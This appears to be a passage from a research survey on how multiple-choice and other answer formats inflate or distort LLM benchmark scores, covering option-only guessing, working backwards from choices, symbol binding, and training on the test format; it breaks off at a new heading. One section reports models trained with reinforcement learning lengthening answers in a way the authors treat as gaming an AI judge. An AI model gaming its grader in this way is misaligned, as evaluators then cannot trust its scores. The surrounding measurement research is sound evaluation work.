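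Format skill may instead grow with ability. If every model's format skill were exactly 0.4 times its ability, the standard deviations would still be 10 and 4, and the ranking by ability would not change, but the gaps would be wrong. Two models 10 points apart in ability would score 14 points apart. If the correlation were only 0.5, it would add 40 to the variance of the average, beyond what ability and format skill each contribute. Mixing formats doesn't reduce this addition, because the skill for each format has the same correlation with ability.

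Finally, skills in different formats may be related. A model that follows instructions closely might do well both at replying with just a letter and at replying with just a number. Desai and colleagues found that free-text tests marked by a model formed a fairly distinct group, but that multiple-choice tests and free-response tests marked by exact matching were hard to tell apart. In the human studies that Podsakoff and colleagues used, the average correlations between methods ranged from 0.33 to 0.57. If format skills correlate at 0.5, using four equally common formats reduces the influence of those skills on the average only as much as 1.6 independent formats would, the same as the 12-to-4 split. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of formats would do no better than two independent ones.

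## What does a multiple-choice test reward besides knowing the answer?

A multiple-choice item contains more information than the question alone. It shows the right answer, several wrong ones that somebody had to invent, and the kind of answer the examiner wants. Some ways a model can use that information require knowledge of the subject and others require almost none, so it is hard to say how much of a score comes from skill with the format.

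### Guessing and elimination

Guessing is the simplest thing a multiple-choice test rewards besides knowledge. On a four-option test, a model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses blindly on the rest scores 70% on average, and one that knows 40% scores 55%. Guessing narrows the gap between them from 20 points to 15, but it can't put the weaker model ahead except by luck.

A multiple-choice test also rewards eliminating wrong options, which improves the odds of guessing correctly. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) reproduces an item from an exam for Ukrainian judges that asks what a person under 14 may do independently. The options are to exercise property rights in protected intellectual work, to dispose of a bank deposit in their own name, to perform minor everyday transactions, or to perform various everyday transactions. A model that has never learned the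 rule might still eliminate the last option because "various" is too vague for a statute, raising its chance from one in four to one in three. This requires some familiarity with legal language, but less knowledge than answering from the rule itself.

### Finding the answer without the question

A model can sometimes choose the right answer without seeing the question. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four open models only the options from ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model scored clearly higher than it would have by always choosing the most common answer letter. Llama 2 reached 58.5% on HellaSwag, about 33 points above that baseline.

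They then tested three explanations. To check for memorised test items, they showed the question with four identical copies of the right answer, with four blank options, or with no options. Only a model that remembered the item could pick the right letter, and the scores stayed close to the baseline. Next, they asked the models to judge each option separately. On ARC and MMLU, the models did worse this way than when they saw all four options together, so they seemed to be comparing the options. Finally, they asked the models to write the missing question and answer it. In a sample of 43 ARC items where Llama 2 wrote an answerable question and chose the right option, 42% of its questions had the same meaning as the original.

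An item from *BenchMarker* (2026) shows how different these strategies can be. The options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model could choose the can because it is the only drink, which is a shallow cue. Or it could use some knowledge of materials to reason that the other three don't degrade, so the question is probably about recycling and the can is the right answer.

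Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, found both kinds of strategy in newer models. Without the questions, GPT-5 got 55.7% of ARC items right. On an item about exothermic reactions, the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because it was the only option that didn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model wrongly chose the bottle.

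Shallow cues like this were less common in successful attempts than in failed ones. When models guessed the missing ARC question and answered correctly, their guess matched the original's meaning 83% of the time, compared with 9% when they answered incorrectly. The evidence comes from the models' written reasoning, which may not show how they reached an answer, although it passed three standard checks.

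Some models from 2026 can often guess the right answers on professional exams from the options alone. When Ovcharov gave Claude Haiku 4.5 only the options from 11,990 judges' exam items, it scored 38.3%. Ovcharov then removed the items that this model could reliably guess, and it scored 20.4% on the remaining 8,128. But GPT-5.6 still scored 51.5% on those remaining items without seeing the questions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49.3%. Most of the other models did little better than their preference for certain letters would explain.

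Ovcharov found no evidence that the two models were recalling the published exam. GPT-5.6 scores about 96% when it can see the questions, so a more likely explanation is that it knows enough law to recognise a genuine rule among invented ones. An examiner would want to reward that knowledge, even if not with a test that hides the questions. Options-only accuracy therefore doesn't separate skill with the format from knowledge of the subject.

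### Solving the problem with help from the options

In quantitative subjects, a model can work backwards from the answer options. In one question from *STEER-ME* (2025), an economics benchmark, a wallet maker must decide how much more capital to invest. The question gives formulas for output and cost, the likely prices, and four options: 0.44, 0.14, 1.1 and 0.09. The intended method is to write profit as a function of the investment and use calculus to find the maximum. GPT-4o instead tried each option in the profit formula. The profits are about 7.10, 7.01, 6.64 and 6.97, so 0.44 is the best option.

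The researchers checked some of GPT-4o's and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's correct responses to such problems, and all of them used this shortcut. When GPT-4o had to finish its reasoning before it saw the options, its accuracy fell from 33.2% to 27.1%, which is close to guessing.

Options also let a model make a small calculation error and still answer correctly. A model that gets 0.46 for the wallet maker will probably choose 0.44, since no other option is close.

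Answer options can also reveal what kind of answer is expected. Suppose 2,000 identical shoppers each buy 50 − 2p loaves at a price of p, and the question asks for demand when p is 10. Each shopper buys 30 loaves, so total demand is 60,000. A model might forget to multiply by the number of shoppers and answer 30, but it is unlikely to do so if all four options are in the tens of thousands. *STEER-ME* reports that, on real test items, models often left out this multiplication when they reasoned without the options and included it when they could see them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy was 38% when the correct answer had five digits and 72% when it had six, perhaps because a very large number is a stronger hint.

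### Linking the answer to its letter

A multiple-choice test also rewards matching the answer to its letter, which researchers call symbol binding. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, isolated this step with items that state their own answer, such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" with the options A. yellow, B. grey, C. blue and D. pink. Every model they tested could always produce the colour as a word, but some did badly when they had to give the letter.

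Wiegreffe and colleagues also tested copies of Olmo 7B, an open model, saved at different points in its training. Accuracy on the colour items jumped from near chance to almost 100% between training steps 80,000 and 100,000, though the model still did poorly on harder tests. Before the jump, a low multiple-choice score would have been poor evidence of how much the model knew.

To find where in the network the answer letter is chosen, researchers ran an item twice with the right answer in different positions, then copied the internal state of one layer from the second run into the first. If the reply switches to the second run's letter, that layer contains the choice of letter. In the version of Olmo 7B trained to follow instructions, copying layer 24 of 32 switched the reply on both the colour items and HellaSwag. The layers that then raised the probability of the chosen letter were also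 largely the same across the colour items, HellaSwag and MMLU. This is direct evidence that the model uses the same mechanism in tests on unrelated subjects.

Unfamiliar answer labels take more processing. When the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X, Olmo first favoured letters from A to D and switched to the labels in the prompt only in later layers. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) describes a possible explanation from earlier work, in which the model first finds the answer's position in the list and then looks up the symbol at that position.

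### Measuring what the options add

In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown measured the combined effect of these mechanisms for 27 models on 15 benchmarks. GSM8K and MATH normally have no options, so the researchers used versions whose wrong options came from other models' mistakes. They presented the questions in five main ways.

| What the model received | How it answered | What this shows |
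|---|---|---|
| Options only | Reasoned, then chose | How much the options give away |
| Question only | Reasoned, then wrote an answer | Performance without options |
| Question and options together | Reasoned, then chose | Ordinary multiple-choice performance |
| Question first, options after the reasoning | Chose a letter, in most cases without further reasoning | Whether the model needs the options while it reasons |
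| Items in which "No other option is correct" replaces one option | Reasoned, then chose | Whether the model depends on seeing the right answer |

Their measure of "exploitation" compares ordinary multiple choice with free text:

E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT × (k − 1)/k

A_MC is accuracy with the options, A_FT is accuracy without them, and k is the number of options. With four options and scores of 90% and 60%, E is (0.90 − 0.25) − 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.20, or 20 points. The same formula can be written as:

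E = A_MC − [A_FT + (1 − A_FT)/k]

The expression in square brackets is the score the model would get if it answered as well as it did in free text and guessed blindly at the rest. In the example, that is 60% plus a quarter of the remaining 40%, or 70%. Guessing therefore accounts for 10 points of the 30-point gap, and other factors account for 20.

The paper describes the 20 points as accuracy that relies on the options "rather than underlying knowledge". The formula can't show that, because a model often needs knowledge to eliminate a wrong answer.

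Models with more than about 50 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, scored 30 to 40 points higher with the options than without them. The paper reports even larger differences for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's o3 must be an exception. It scored 77.34% in free text, so the options could add at most 22.7 points to its score, and its E could be no higher than 17.

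A model can calculate a wrong answer and still get a multiple-choice question right by picking the nearest option. A reasoning model did this on about 23% of the items it got right with options and wrong without them. Gemma 3 12B, a smaller model without built-in reasoning, did so on 86%.

With the questions hidden, Qwen3 32B scored 13 points above chance, and the weakest reasoning model beat the best non-reasoning model. Every model beat chance on ARC, HellaSwag and PIQA (a test of everyday physical knowledge). Scores below chance were mostly on tests that originally had no answer options.

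Better wrong answers helped only partly. MMLU-Pro has ten options per item instead of MMLU's four, and its makers removed questions that most models found easy. To compare the two tests, the researchers rescaled options-only accuracy so that 0 means chance and 1 means a perfect score:

(k × accuracy − 1)/(k − 1)

On this scale, scores of 32.5% with four options and 19% with ten both equal 0.10. Nearly all the models without built-in reasoning gained less from MMLU-Pro's options than from MMLU's, though they still beat chance. Reasoning models, however, gained more from MMLU-Pro's options than the other models did from MMLU's.

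### Taking away the right answer

If a model depends on recognising the right answer in a list, its score should fall when that answer is removed. In a quarter of the four-option items, the researchers replaced the right answer with "No other option is correct". In the rest, they replaced a wrong answer with the same phrase, so a model that always chose it would do no better than chance.

The reasoning models' lead over the others fell from 12.63 points with the question hidden to 5.29 points with the new option in place, so part of the lead seems to have depended on the right answer being in the list. But the reasoning models chose the new option 55.82% of the time, compared with 30.05% for the others, and their written reasoning suggests that they often suspected a trick question. Choosing the new option on more than half the items left them fewer chances to use any cues in the remaining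 options, so some of the fall probably comes from this suspicion.

A habit of avoiding options such as "none of the other answers" can also distort the test. *None of the Others* (2025) replaced the right answer in every item with this option, and accuracy fell by 10% to 92.5% of its original value, depending on the model. Some models scored below chance. The paper treats the drop mainly as a sign of memorisation, but it also suggests that models have learned that this kind of option is rarely correct. In *STEER-ME*, Claude 3 Haiku chose such an option in only 5% of the items where it was right, which looks like a general reluctance to pick it.

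*Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports a similarly pronounced drop across models when "none of the above" was the right answer rather than an extra wrong option. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the drop for several models, including Qwen2.5 and OLMo3, as one would expect if they were working out more answers themselves.

### Reasoning before the options appear

Multiple choice remained a good proxy for free-text performance when models did all their reasoning before they saw the options. A model without built-in reasoning can work through the question, receive the options and then reply with a single letter. It has no chance to try each option in a formula or reread the question with the options in mind, so it can do little more than match its answer to one of them or guess.

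This comparison has limits. The researchers call free-text accuracy "downstream performance", but they measured it on the same benchmark questions, not on real tasks. They also counted an item as right if the model answered correctly in either free text or the two-step version. This allowed for mistakes in choosing the letter, but it also means the combined score cannot fall below the free-text score.

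Most reasoning models can't take the two-step test as intended, because they start reasoning again once the options appear. They did slightly better this way than in ordinary multiple choice. Qwen3 was an exception, because the researchers could turn off its reasoning for the last step. It then lost more of its advantage than any model without built-in reasoning.

Results from AI agents support the same conclusion. In *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026) tested three agents that search through videos for evidence. They hid the answer options until the last step, after the search. Across six benchmarks, the agents still scored at most 3.4 points lower than they did on ordinary multiple choice. The options therefore helped mostly with choosing an answer and little with guiding the search. At the last step, the agents could still reason about the options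 and all their evidence together.

### Other reasons for the gap

Strict marking makes free-text scores look worse. In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, the grading program rounded the answer key to as many decimal places as the model gave, then compared the two numbers. If the key is 0.44 and the model writes 0.437, the program marks it wrong, even though the same calculation would lead to the right option in multiple choice.

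Answer options can make a large difference to scores on video tests. On EgoSchema, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 80.6% with options, but only 22.6% or 30.2% in free text, depending on which model judged the answers. When another model matched those answers to the nearest option, the score rose to 73.9%. Either the judges were too strict, or the answers were too vague to count as correct but specific enough to point to one option. Matching recovered much less of the gap on Video-MME v2, where the model scored 68.2% with options, 43.6% or 38.0% in free text, and 49.3% after matching.

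People also score higher when a question comes with answer options. *SpatiaLab* (2026) tested spatial reasoning in 25 models that can read images, and they scored an average of 23.0 points higher with options than without. People scored 22.6 points higher. Some of the models' gap could still come from skill at the format, since people also guess and eliminate options. The gap ranged from 12 to 32 points among the models, which could affect comparisons between them.

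The score gap between formats can differ across models without changing their ranking. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared the two formats on one day's news questions. The gap ranged from about 11% for Gemini 3 Pro to about 22% for GPT-4o-mini, but the models ranked in the same order in both formats.

Multiple choice can also lower scores. When *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) removed the options from a test about what the characters in a story believe, reasoning models improved substantially. With options, they had often looked for reasons to support particular choices instead of following the story. Qwen3-8B without reasoning fell from 55.7% to 51.0% when the options were removed.

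Scoring rules can also cause correct choices to be marked wrong. In one run, the official program for the video test QBench-Video scored Gemini 3.6 Flash at 17.3%, but Piercy and colleagues got 50.8% from the same replies with a more flexible program. Most of the replies put the letter in parentheses, which the official program didn't accept.

### Which mechanisms carry across subjects?

Guessing and symbol binding, the ability to link an answer to its letter, work in any subject that uses lettered options. Unlike blind guessing, symbol binding can favour one model over another with the same knowledge, but mainly when the models tested include small or unfinished ones, because a leading model that can pass professional exams has already learned it.

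Working backwards from the options and choosing the nearest number are strategies that work in mathematics, physics and economics, but not in history. They could still affect a large part of a technical battery. Elimination and guessing the missing question work in almost any subject, but they depend on partial knowledge. A model that knows more chemistry can rule out more chemistry options, so the gain is tied to the ability the test is meant to measure.

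A specific cue to the right answer usually appears in only one dataset. In HellaSwag, for example, people wrote the right endings and a model wrote the wrong ones, so a model may be able to tell them apart by style. Even two law exams can differ in the cues they contain. Ovcharov found no advantage from seeing only the options on LEXam, where the options are references such as "i and iii" to statements in the question. Including many datasets in a battery is a reasonable defence against flaws like these.

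A general ability to find cues would be a bigger problem. If many item writers make similar mistakes, a model that is good at spotting them could gain on many tests, even if the cues differ. *MedQA-MM* (2026) found that a program trained to guess from the options alone beat chance on every medical image dataset the paper covered. This shows that cues are common, but it is only weak evidence that one model can find them all. Stronger evidence is that reasoning models did better across many benchmarks with the questions hidden. But their 12.63-point lead doesn't mean they would gain that much on a normal test, because they already know many of the answers they could otherwise have guessed.

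## Does practice with one format raise scores on many tests?

Finished models differ in size, data and training, so comparing them can't show which difference produced a skill. Training experiments give more direct evidence. If a model practises multiple choice and its scores rise on tests of unrelated subjects, but not when the same questions are asked without answer options, the practice has taught it a format skill. Researchers have found much of this pattern in base models from before late 2023 and in two models with 8 and 9 billion parameters. It is much less clear whether the pattern holds for the largest current models.

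### Older and newer models at equal compute

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models from 2021 to 2024, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Base models have been trained to predict the text of a huge collection of documents (pretraining) but not trained further as assistants.

The researchers divided the models at November 2023, around the time developers' reports began to mention practices that amount to training on the test task. The developers of Qwen and Olmo 1.7 put instructions with sample responses into the pretraining data. StableLM 2's developers rewrote some of their data to look more like question answering. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their data mix by checking how different mixes affected benchmark scores.

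Many newer models had also used more compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in training, which raises scores by itself. The researchers estimated compute as 6 × parameters × tokens, where tokens are the words and word fragments in the training data. Llama 3 8B has 8 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens, which gives about 7 × 10²³ operations. The older Llama 2 70B is almost nine times as large but learned from only 2 trillion tokens, which gives about 8 × 10²³, so the two models count as near equals. The researchers then fitted this equation to the scores:

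accuracy = chance level + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

C is compute, and c is the point where scores begin to rise above chance. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute. θ was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

Next, the researchers fine-tuned all 56 models, training them further on a smaller dataset that was the same for every model. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks, and for GSM8K, they used about 600,000 mathematics problems. The gap between newer and older models shrank to about half a point on each test, too small to distinguish from zero. Older models gained far more than newer ones, and those that had scored at chance often improved by more than 10 points.

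To test whether practice alone could create such a lead, the researchers fine-tuned the larger of the older models and compared them with the unmodified older models. The fine-tuned versions led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models had. Further training for both groups cut the gap to 0.6 points. Practice can therefore produce a lead this large, but that doesn't prove it did so in the newer models, since most of their developers haven't published the training data.

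The date itself doesn't seem to matter. When the researchers instead divided the same models by language, those trained on both English and Chinese led those trained mainly on English by 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K, and equal training again removed the lead. The pattern also appeared in 36 chat and instruction-following models, where equal training reduced the newer models' lead from 6.3 points to 0.1 on MMLU and from 15.4 to 2.7 on GSM8K.

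### The same questions with and without options

These results could simply mean that the newer models had learned more facts and mathematics, and that the extra training helped the older ones catch up. To separate format from content, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ran ARC and HellaSwag both with cloze scoring, as the first Open LLM Leaderboard did, and as multiple choice in the style of MMLU. They also ran MMLU with cloze scoring.

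The table gives the size of the gap between newer and older models at equal compute, in percentage points.

| Test | Cloze scoring | Multiple choice | Multiple choice after equal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The newer models led by 7 to 12 points on the three tests when shown the answer options, but had no significant lead on any of them under cloze scoring, which leaves the options out. Leaked test questions are an unlikely cause of the difference, because a remembered answer should help under cloze scoring too.

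The last column shows that, after equal practice, the newer models also lost their lead on the multiple-choice versions, where any extra knowledge should still have helped them. This makes it less likely that cloze scoring was too insensitive to detect a difference in knowledge, a concern that the published Llama scores on ARC also raised.

It is also possible that the fine-tuning damaged the newer models instead of helping the older ones catch up. Several models, including Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B, got worse at the standard setting, so the researchers used a gentler one for them. They also tried five settings for each newer model and kept the one with the best MMLU score, but did not do this for the older models. Even with this advantage, the newer models led by only half a point.

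These gaps look like the result of a weakness shared by all three tests. If the tests were combined into a battery, the newer models would lead by about 10 points on average with multiple choice, but the gap would be less than 1 point with cloze scoring.

The practice questions also had little to do with most of these subjects. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, point out that the multiple-choice training set is mostly reading comprehension. Questions about a passage of text teach a model very little chemistry or law, but like MMLU questions, they require it to pick from a list of options.

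### Five harder tests

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated the comparison on five of the six tests in the second Open LLM Leaderboard. They reused the models they had already fine-tuned and added no practice material for the new tests. Before the fine-tuning, the newer models had a significant lead on all five.

| Test | Gap before equal training | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 |
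| MuSR | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| BBH | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| MATH (hardest level) | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The gaps look small partly because even the best models scored low on these hard tests. The lead on GPQA, MuSR and MMLU-Pro was 12 to 15% of the difference between the best and worst models' scores, close to the 15% on MMLU.

Hugging Face had considered GPQA and MuSR unlikely to be contaminated. Newer models still led on both, but the lead disappeared after practice with other multiple-choice questions. Keeping test items secret or writing new ones therefore does not protect against an advantage gained from practice with the format.

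On MMLU-Pro and MATH, the lead shrank but remained significant, perhaps partly because the practice was too different from the tests. Most of the practice questions had four options instead of MMLU-Pro's ten, so the models had practised answering A to D but not E to J. When the researchers randomly removed six wrong options from each MMLU-Pro question, equal training cut the lead from 4.9 points to 1.6, which was no longer significant. This suggests that practice with four options only partly prepares a model for ten.

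### Practising one format or four

A more direct test is to train the same model on different formats and score it on matched items. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* does this with questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks in English and Chinese, including MMLU, MMLU-Pro and GPQA. Four language models screened out questions that make no sense without their options, then rewrote the rest as multiple choice, true or false, fill in the blank and open questions, with three wordings of each. This produced 11,842 items in four formats. Human reviewers checked a sample of the rewrites and judged that about 92% kept the intended answer.

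The researchers set aside some items for testing and fine-tuned three versions of GLM4-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, on the others. They trained the first version only on multiple-choice items. The second had the same number of training examples, but a random 30% of its items appeared in all four formats and the rest only as multiple choice. The third was trained on every item in all four formats, which made its training set about twice as large.

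For each format, the researchers counted an item as solved if the model answered at least two of the three wordings correctly. The table gives the percentage of items solved.

| Training | Multiple choice | True or false | Fill in the blank | Open question | At least one format | All four formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7 | 62.6 | 24.8 | 26.6 | 76.7 | 12.1 |
| Multiple choice only | 53.2 | 63.5 | 22.6 | 26.6 | 81.6 | 12.1 |
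| 30% of items in four formats | 51.6 | 73.9 | 28.0 | 30.7 | 90.4 | 17.0 |
| All items in four formats | 52.7 | 77.5 | 32.5 | 34.2 | 92.2 | 19.6 |

Practice with multiple choice alone raised the model's multiple-choice score by 5.5 points. It did not help with formats in which the model has to produce the answer itself. The score on open questions did not change, and the fill-in-the-blank score fell by about 2 points.

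If a battery's composite score were a simple average and every test were multiple choice, this practice would add 5.5 points. If the four formats had equal weight, it would add only 1.1. Mixed formats offer less protection against a developer who practises all of them. The version with 30% of its items in four formats would gain 5.6 points on the same mixed battery, though some of that gain is worth having because the model also answers more open questions correctly.

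### Solved once, or solved every time

The last two columns of the table show what the paper calls pass@4, the share of items solved in at least one format, and pass^4, the share solved in all four. True-or-false questions inflate pass@4 because a model can solve half of them by guessing at random. Each item has three wordings and counts as solved if the model gets at least two right, which happens in four of the eight equally likely patterns of right and wrong guesses.

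Blind guessing among four options also solves about 16% of the multiple-choice items. A model that knew nothing, and never got a blank or an open question right, would still have a pass@4 of about 58%:

1 − (1 − 0.50) × (1 − 0.16) ≈ 0.58

GLM4-9B's 76.7% is much less impressive compared with that figure. Some of the later rise to 92.2% must also come from better true-or-false answers, which a model can improve without gaining much new knowledge.

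Guessing adds almost nothing to pass^4, because a model can rarely guess the answer to an open question twice. But pass^4 probably understates what the model knows, because it can't be higher than the score in the hardest format, and a single badly rewritten question can make the model fail an item.

The paper also measures a model's consistency across formats by dividing pass^4 by pass@4. Multiple-choice practice lowered this ratio from 15.8% to 14.8%, entirely because pass@4 rose. The share of items the model solved in all four formats (pass^4) did not change.

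Llama-3.1-8B gave similar results. Practice with multiple choice raised its pass@4 from 67.1% to 75.0%, but its pass^4 only from 6.7% to 6.8%. Practice with all four formats doubled pass^4 to 13.4%.

The researchers also tested the GLM4-9B versions on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), which wasn't among the six sources. Multiple-choice practice raised the score on BBH's multiple-choice questions from 54.3% to 56.0% and lowered it on the open questions from 23.4% to 22.3%. Both changes are in the expected direction, but they are small, and the two sets of questions differ in content as well as format. These results are therefore weaker evidence that the skill carries over to new tests than those from the reformulated ARC and HellaSwag.

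### Does the effect survive in larger models?

Before any of this training, GLM4-32B solved 26.0% of the items in all four formats, compared with 12.1% for the 9-billion-parameter model. It was also more consistent (28.9%) than the smaller model was even after the smaller model had practised every item in four formats (21.3%). Practice in all four formats still helped the larger model, raising its pass^4 to 31.1%. The comparison includes no version of the larger model that practised only multiple choice, so it is unknown whether such practice would have raised one score without changing the others, as it did in the smaller model.

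The older base models also suggest that the benefit of practice levels off. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that, without practice, MMLU scores first rose above chance at about 10²² operations of compute, roughly the scale of Pythia 6.9B. After 64,000 practice questions, they did so at about 6 × 10²⁰, the scale of Pythia 410M, which has about a seventeenth as many parameters. The format had apparently kept many small models from scoring above chance on material they had already learned. Once a model can pick an option reliably, further practice adds much less.

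The leading models of late 2026 are well past that point. If they still differ in format skill, it is more likely in subtler skills, such as eliminating wrong options or working backwards from the choices given, which neither experiment isolates.

### Format or content?

Fine-tuning can teach a subject as well as a format. The cloze results make it unlikely that subject learning explains the multiple-choice gaps, but GSM8K has no such check, and training on 600,000 mathematics problems may well have taught the older models some mathematics. The 19-point lead on GSM8K is therefore weaker evidence of a format skill than the smaller lead on MMLU.

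The choice of practice material also matters. When Wang and Heckel fine-tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets in turn, its score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, varied by more than 16 points. The same training may not suit every model, and it may teach more than the format. Using a reinforcement learning method instead, they nearly erased an average lead of 27 points that specialised mathematics models had over their base model, though DeepSeek-R1-Distill kept an advantage.

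Equal training also corrects for differences in earlier practice only if practice eventually stops helping. Otherwise, models that began with more practice would still be ahead at the end. The near-zero gaps on MMLU suggest that 100,000 questions were enough to reach that point, but the same result would appear if the fine-tuning had taught the older models whatever else they lacked. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) found that full fine-tuning "moves every input in nearly the same direction", which seems more like a general adjustment than learning thousands of new facts, but the adjustment may not concern format.

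### Facts that appear in one format and not another

A model may know a fact and be able to use a format, yet fail to give the fact in that format. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tested 105 saved copies of Olmo 3 7B, taken at different points in its training, on 230 simple facts, such as capital cities and company headquarters. They asked for each fact in six ways: finishing a sentence, filling in a blank, answering an open question, choosing the right option from four, choosing the wrong option from two, and judging a statement true or false.

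The researchers treated a format as usable once the model could reliably retrieve at least a quarter of the facts when tested in that format. Sentence completion and filling in blanks reached that point after 70,000 training steps, open questions after 85,000 and ordinary multiple choice after 99,000. Questions that asked the model to choose the wrong option took 868,000 steps, and true or false became usable only in a later stage of training on long documents. A true-or-false battery run during most of pretraining would have missed many facts that the model could already retrieve in other formats.

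If the model kept each fact in one place, a fact it could retrieve in one format should become available in any other format it could use. Elhelo and colleagues found 1,031 combinations of fact and format that could test this. In 47.9% of them, the fact had not appeared by the expected point. The figure was 50.3% for the 32-billion-parameter version, so the inconsistency didn't disappear with size.

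Transfer also depended on which format came first. Excluding true-or-false questions, when the model first retrieved a fact by completing a sentence, filling in a blank or answering an open question, the fact became available in another format on time in 40 to 90% of cases, depending on the pair of formats. When the model first retrieved a fact by choosing between options, the range was 3 to 42%. Elhelo and colleagues suggest that choosing an answer requires less knowledge of a fact than producing one. Some of the gap between multiple-choice and open answers may therefore come from partial knowledge rather than practice with the format.

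They also found evidence of this separation inside other models. For each fact and format, they searched for a small set of network components that the model needed for that combination. In one representative case, disabling these components reduced success on the chosen combination by 29 to 89%, while success on the same fact in other formats changed by at most 8%. In another case, disabling the components cut accuracy by 20 to 72% when the model answered directly, but by only 12 to 30% when it wrote out its reasoning first. Models that reason before they answer may therefore depend less on the format of a question, at least for well-known facts.

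### When the answer is a list of instructions

Free-text tests can also reward format skills. *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 7,000 practical tasks, such as glazing nuts in a slow cooker or selling a share of an apartment, across 14 topics. The model writes numbered steps, and another model checks them for any mistake that would keep the reader from reaching the goal. The researchers then trained three models with reinforcement learning, rewarding good answers, and the models' scores rose by 10 to 13 points.

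Answer length clearly affected the scores. Qwen3-8B scored 38.5% before training. After training with rewards that ignored length, it wrote answers 53% longer than the reference answers and scored 67.0%. With a reward for staying near the reference length, it scored 48.6%. The extra words may have added some useful detail, but Chang and colleagues treated most of the difference as gaming the judge and kept the length reward for their main results.

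Chang and colleagues then tested whether the remaining gains came from learning the expected format. They applied the same reinforcement learning to copies of Olmo 3 7B from different points in pretraining, reasoning that a model should be able to learn a format at any stage. Scores rose by 3.6 points for a copy 10% of the way through pretraining and by 20.3 points for the final copy. Formatting errors also fell mostly early in pretraining. The share of answers with the wrong number of steps dropped from 22% in the first copy they checked to 7% in the one at 10%, but scores kept rising long afterwards. They concluded that the gains did not come mainly from learning the format.

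This is good evidence against a simple skill, such as numbering the steps correctly, but less convincing against subtler ones, because a format skill can itself depend on how far training has progressed. In the facts experiment, Olmo 3 needed far longer to handle some formats than others.

Chang and colleagues also proposed a check whose results instead suggest that the gains came from format. They wrote that, if so, training on one topic should help broadly across topics. In the appendix, Qwen3-8B gained 10.1 points overall from training on all 14 topics and 9.4 points from training on science, mathematics and technology alone. The science-only training raised its score on crime and law by 14.9 points, more than the 8.4 points it gained on science. Training on food and dining alone added only 5.6 points overall, but it too raised the score on every topic.

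This looks like format learning by the researchers' own criterion. It could also be a real improvement in the general ability to write complete instructions, such as remembering to state a waiting time or a temperature. The topic results can't show which explanation is right, because every topic uses the same kind of answer and the same judge.

The gains were mostly limited to this kind of task. On 12 other benchmarks, covering knowledge, mathematics, code, logic and chat, the average change for each of the three models was between 0.1 and 1.1 points. The training would therefore have raised mainly one score in a battery where how-to instructions were one test among many, but every score in a battery made up of the 14 how-to topics.

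## Do scores fall together when options are reordered or questions reworded?

Training experiments need models that researchers can retrain. An easier experiment works on any model, including commercial ones. Researchers make a change to a test that shouldn't matter, called a perturbation, and see whether the score changes. When a small perturbation lowers scores in many subjects at once, what it takes away from the model determines whether we can conclude that all those scores relied on a single skill.

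The two most common perturbations, reordering the options and rewording the question, both keep the same set of options. A model can still rule out bad options or plug each one into a formula. Its score could therefore stay the same under both changes even if much of that score comes from multiple-choice skill.

A preference for certain answer positions makes a model's score unstable, but doesn't raise it when the right answers are spread evenly across positions. Suppose a model knows 60% of the answers on a four-option test and answers "A" to everything else. With the right answers spread evenly, it scores 70%, the same as if it had guessed at random on the questions it didn't know. It scores 100% if the examiner moves every right answer to A, and 60% if they are all moved to B. That 40-point range reveals the preference, even though the preference did not inflate the original score.

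| Change | What stays the same | What a different score can reveal | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering the options | Question, option texts and labels | A preference for certain positions or letters | Memory of the original order, or options that made more sense in sequence |
| Relabelling the options | Question, option texts and their order | A preference for certain labels, or trouble linking an answer to its label | A scorer that misreads the new labels |
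| Lengthening one option | Question, number and order of options | A preference for long answers | Added words that give a hint |
| Rewording the question | Options, labels and response format | Familiarity with the original wording | A change of meaning |
| Rewording the instructions | Question and options | Dependence on the prompt template | A scorer that rejects a new style of reply |
| Repeating the test unchanged | Everything | How much answers vary by chance | Unannounced changes to a commercial model |

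### Reordering the options

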